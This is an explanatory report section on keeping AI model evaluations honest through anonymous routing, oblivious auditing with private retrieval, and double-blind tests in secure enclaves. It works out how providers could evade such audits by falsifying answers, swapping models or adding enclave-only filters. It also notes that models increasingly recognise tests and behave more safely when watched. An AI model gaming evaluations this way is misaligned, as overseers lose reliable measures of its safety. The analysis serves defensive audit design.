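Anonymous routing needs no help from the provider, but the provider still receives every prompt. An evaluator can instead identify itself, get the provider to agree to a test, and hide either which of many questions count (oblivious auditing) or all of the questions (double-blind evaluation).

A provider that knows about a test has an opportunity to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software in some cars used speed, steering-wheel position and other readings to recognise the official test. The rest of the time, the software let the emission controls underperform. They point out that an AI developer would hardly need such a detector, because it usually knows about every test and controls the model throughout.

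### Oblivious auditing

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues designed an oblivious auditing protocol called R²esPIR. They assume that a regulator can force the provider to take part. With 400 test questions hidden among 2,000, it works like this:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a candidate set of 2,000 questions. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The provider runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers, which are yes-or-no decisions in the basic version. It sends the auditor a digest, a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole collection. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but it prevents the provider from changing them later without the auditor noticing.
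3. The auditor picks 400 of the questions at random and retrieves their answers without revealing which ones it picked.
4. The auditor calculates the score from those 400 answers.

If the auditor waits for the digest before picking the 400, a leak of its choice comes too late to help the provider.

The retrieval in step 3 uses a technique called private information retrieval. Suppose the stored answers are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the auditor wants the fourth. It sends the list 0, 0, 0, 1, with each number encrypted separately. The provider multiplies each stored answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results:

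$$1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1 = 1$$

The provider can do this without decrypting anything because the encryption is homomorphic, meaning it allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The sum is also encrypted, and only the auditor can read it. The provider can't distinguish an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1, and it includes every stored answer in the calculation, so it doesn't learn which answer the auditor wanted.

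R²esPIR uses a fast version called VeriSimplePIR, which arranges the answers in a grid and lets the auditor select a column. The auditor can also check that the replies come from the collection described by the digest. With a 128-kibibyte collection, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, one retrieval took 1.1 milliseconds and used 8 kibibytes of traffic. At that speed, 500 retrievals would take about half a second (own calculations), not counting set-up.

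The auditor could hide its choice equally well by downloading all 2,000 answers. Private retrieval is meant to limit how much the provider reveals about its model, which may be a trade secret. The auditor seems to learn more than Godinot and colleagues suggest, though. They write that it learns only the answers it picked, but each reply contains a whole encrypted column, and the auditor has the key to decrypt it.

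### How many answers the provider has to falsify

Godinot and colleagues analyse an audit that, like AUDITOPUS, measures the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Let $d$ be the true gap in the audit set, and $\varepsilon$ the largest gap the auditor accepts. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by one divided by the size of the group, so each change has the most effect in the smaller group. If that group has $n_{min}$ questions, a provider that knows the audit set must change at least

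$$m \geq \lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{min} \rceil$$

answers to pass. Suppose the audit has 400 questions, 200 about each group, and the model's gap is 0.06 when the limit is 0.05. The provider has to hide a disparity of 0.01, which takes $0.01 \times 200 = 2$ changes. Two false answers out of 400 turn a fail into a pass.

The auditor can look for false answers with planted checks. If it plants $k$ checks among $n$ questions, and the provider fails to recognise each check with probability $q$, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

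$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

If the provider never recognises the checks ($q = 1$), 20 of them have a $1 - (1 - 2/400)^{20}$, or about 9.5%, chance of catching at least one of the two false answers. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 questions in advance (own calculation), and would then have little reason to ask them.

In an oblivious audit, the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will retrieve, so it has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap in the 400 retrieved answers may by chance be larger than the gap in all 2,000. Godinot and colleagues prove that the provider can pass with probability at least $1-\delta$ by changing

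$$\left\lceil \left(|d_C| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{min}}}\right) N_{min} \right\rceil$$

answers, where $d_C$ is the true gap in the candidate set and $N_{min}$ is the size of its smaller group. The square root is the safety margin.

A larger candidate set requires more false answers, but that alone doesn't make them easier to catch. With 1,000 questions about each group, hiding a disparity of 0.01 takes ten false answers instead of two. That is still one answer in 200, so a planted check is no more likely to hit a false one.

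For a 95% chance of passing with 200 retrieved answers per group, the formula gives a safety margin of 0.21, about four times the 0.05 limit. The provider can't reduce a gap below zero, so its safest option is to remove the gap entirely, which takes 60 changes. The table compares the provider's options (own calculations, assuming that about half of all decisions are positive and that the provider recognises none of the 20 checks).

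| What the provider does | Answers changed | Chance of passing if not caught | Chance that the checks catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the audit set and hides 0.01 | 2 of 400 | 100% | 9.5% |
| Doesn't know the audit set and hides 0.01 | 10 of 2,000 | About 50% | 9.5% |
| Doesn't know the audit set and hides the whole gap | 60 of 2,000 | About 75% | 46% |

Hiding the audit set therefore forces the provider to choose between a higher risk of failing the audit and a higher risk of getting caught. But the theorem gives a sufficient number of changes to pass, not the minimum, so it doesn't prove that a provider has to falsify that many answers. Even a provider that changed nothing would pass about 43% of the time, because a sample of 400 is too small to reliably distinguish a gap of 0.06 from one of 0.05 (own calculation).

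### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied the formulas to models they had trained on three public datasets, which cover credit-card defaults, the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend (COMPAS), and hate speech on Twitter (HateDay). They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap and that it recognised 20% of the planted checks. Each audit set was half the size of its candidate set.

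The biggest gap was between racial groups in COMPAS. Hiding half of it took 39 false answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under R²esPIR. With 50 planted checks, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. For HateDay, divided by language, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The smaller language group made up just 8% of the candidate set and the gap was small, so a few false answers were enough to hide half of it.

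Godinot and colleagues report that R²esPIR often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The doubling comes mainly from their assumption that the provider hides half of its gap. In all seven of their comparisons, the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so they assumed the provider would do the best it could and hide the whole gap. Hiding all of it instead of half doubles the share of false answers. If the provider had needed to hide nine-tenths of the gap anyway, the share would have risen by only a ninth (own calculations). They also calculated the detection rates from formulas rather than running audits against people trying to beat them.

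An auditor can reduce the problem of small groups by drawing equal numbers of questions from each group. Godinot and colleagues also suggest making the provider answer the questions about the smaller group first. After that, the provider could change only its answers about the larger group, where each change moves the gap less.

### Using anonymous queries as planted checks

An auditor who plants checks needs to know the true answers. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting them from human labelers or from the provider's public API. The API is a better source if the auditor sends the questions through relays. The auditor can then record the answers customers get and compare them with the answers the provider commits to.

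The auditor should do this before proposing the candidate set. Once the provider has the set, it can check incoming prompts against those questions and give the same false answers to everyone who asks them.

The comparison matters most if the provider swaps the whole model. In the Llama 3 example, the host could answer all 2,000 candidate questions with the genuine 70B model, at little cost, and keep serving the 8B model to customers. Private retrieval would hide which 400 answers the auditor picked, but that wouldn't help because all 2,000 would be genuine. But the models' scores differ by 15.4 points, so at least 15.4% of their answers must differ. Twenty checks collected through relays would have about a 96% chance of including at least one question on which the models differ (own calculation). These checks also need questions that the model answers consistently.

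Oblivious auditing gives little protection to confidential questions. The provider reads all 2,000 and can train on them, even if it never learns which ones counted. Godinot and colleagues discuss a stronger version in which the provider runs its model on encrypted prompts. That would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but it requires encrypted calculations at every layer of the model, whereas private retrieval requires a single multiplication. Running a model on encrypted prompts is usually slow and often requires changes to the model.

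### Double-blind evaluation

Another way to keep the questions secret is to run the model in a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. In a double-blind evaluation, the provider puts its model into the enclave, the evaluator puts in its questions, and neither sees what the other put in.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model near the frontier, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The pilot's main purpose was to stop test questions from leaking into training data. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

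The pilot consisted of two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models:

- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed.
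- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wasn't Google's newest small model. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* lists a preview from June 2025, and Google had published results for a successor in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) five months before announcing the pilot.

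Software called PySyft, from the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the tests. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special rights.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed record of the software it is running and checks the record.
3. If the parties' programs have to work closely together, each can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
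4. The provider uploads its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads its prompts and the code for the test. Either can black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. An automatic check confirms that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed should receive them.

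According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators couldn't see Gemini's weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's responses. Trask and colleagues report that the procedure worked, but they don't report how Gemini scored.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial with staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, an openly available model, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own, and tested it on five rows of a public biology dataset, so nothing confidential was at risk. Bucknall and colleagues noted that the evaluator in that trial could see the model's architecture, which companies often keep secret. Blacking out code is meant to solve this problem.

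Encryption adds less than 5% extra computing, according to a figure Trask and colleagues cite from NVIDIA, which makes the graphics chip used in the pilot. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The pilot ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, would need thirteen such chips (own calculation), and the enclave would have to extend securely across all of them.

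### Attestation and trust in the hardware

The signed record in step 2 is called an attestation. Each chip derives a signing key from secret numbers set at the factory, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before running it. The chip signs all the hashes together with a random number supplied by whoever requested the record, which shows that the record is fresh. The evaluator compares the hashes with those of software it has inspected, and releases its prompts only if they match.

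If everything works as designed, the chip manufacturer and the company that runs the machine would have to cooperate to read the prompts. But in the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the machine, and its services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators therefore had to trust Google more.

Rebuilding Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts would have been too much work, so nobody could inspect or automatically check all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this gap. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact operating system, because each build uses private signing keys.

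AVERI therefore depended partly on Google for assurance that Google couldn't read the prompts. This is still better than the usual arrangement, in which a provider promises not to log an evaluator's queries. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify such a promise.

Mistakes in the software around an enclave can also defeat its protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a security audit of WhatsApp's enclave system for AI found 28 problems, eight of them severe (TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave). In one case, the system loaded configuration files after calculating the hashes. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to make the enclave run harmful code, and the attestation would still have looked correct.

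### Is it the model the public gets?

A double-blind test measures the model that the provider uploads, which may not be the one it sells. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit a model for testing at least a week before release, but says that verifying that the tested and released versions match is "a nontrivial problem". Trask and colleagues describe no such check for Gemini.

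Attestation could help if the evaluator extended it to the weights. In the pilot's procedure, the provider uploads the weights after the enclave has started, so a hash of the software doesn't identify them. The enclave could calculate and sign a hash of the weights too. If the provider's public servers ran in enclaves and did the same, anyone could compare the two hashes. A server can also tie its attestation to the encrypted connection, so a customer could confirm that an answer came from the attested server.

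Companies already use enclaves to serve ordinary users. Examples include WhatsApp's system and Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service designed to keep users' data private. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the attestation between Private AI Compute's front end and its model servers, but noted limits to how thoroughly it had covered that part.

Even if the hashes match, a provider could give both versions the same weights but different hidden instructions or safety filters, so the attestation would have to cover those too. An honest provider could also fail the check by serving a compressed copy of the model, which would produce a different hash even if customers hardly noticed the difference.

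Anonymous queries can test for a swap without changes to the provider's servers. The evaluator would run some ordinary prompts, separate from its confidential ones, on the model in the enclave and send the same prompts to the public service from customers' accounts. It could then use Gao and colleagues' method to compare the two sets of answers. The enclave's answers would serve as the trusted reference that evaluators otherwise lack for a closed model.

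If the provider agreed, the enclave could also run Zhu and colleagues' rank test, using the model in the enclave in place of the copy that the evaluator would normally need. For either method, the evaluator would have to match settings such as the hidden instructions and the randomness of the answers, and repeat the comparison from time to time in case the provider replaced the public model.

A match still wouldn't rule out special behaviour during confidential tests. The automatic check on blacked-out code stops that code from sending prompts out of the enclave, but not from changing the answers. A provider could include a filter that recognises dangerous requests and makes the model more cautious when it runs in the enclave. The model might also recognise a test without the provider's help. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that models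 are getting better at this. If the model then behaves more safely than usual, its score will overstate its safety, even though the provider has never seen a prompt.

The table compares the three methods.

| | Anonymous routing | Oblivious auditing (R²esPIR) | Double-blind evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides from the provider | Who sent the query and, with ordinary exits and wording, that it is a test | Which of the candidate questions count | The questions and the model's answers |
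| What the provider still knows | Every prompt | Who is testing, and every candidate question | Who is testing, and when |
| Cooperation needed from the provider | None | Answering the whole candidate set and running the retrieval protocol | Putting its model and code into an enclave |
| Whom or what the evaluator must trust | The relays, especially the entry relay for anonymity and the exit relay for accurate answers | The encryption, and the true answers to its planted checks | The chip manufacturer, the company running the machine, and any code it can't inspect |
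| Remaining ways to cheat | Recognising tests by wording or timing, or getting reports from corrupted relays | Using a better model for the whole candidate set, or falsifying a few answers and hoping to pass | Uploading a different model from the public one, or making it behave better inside the enclave |
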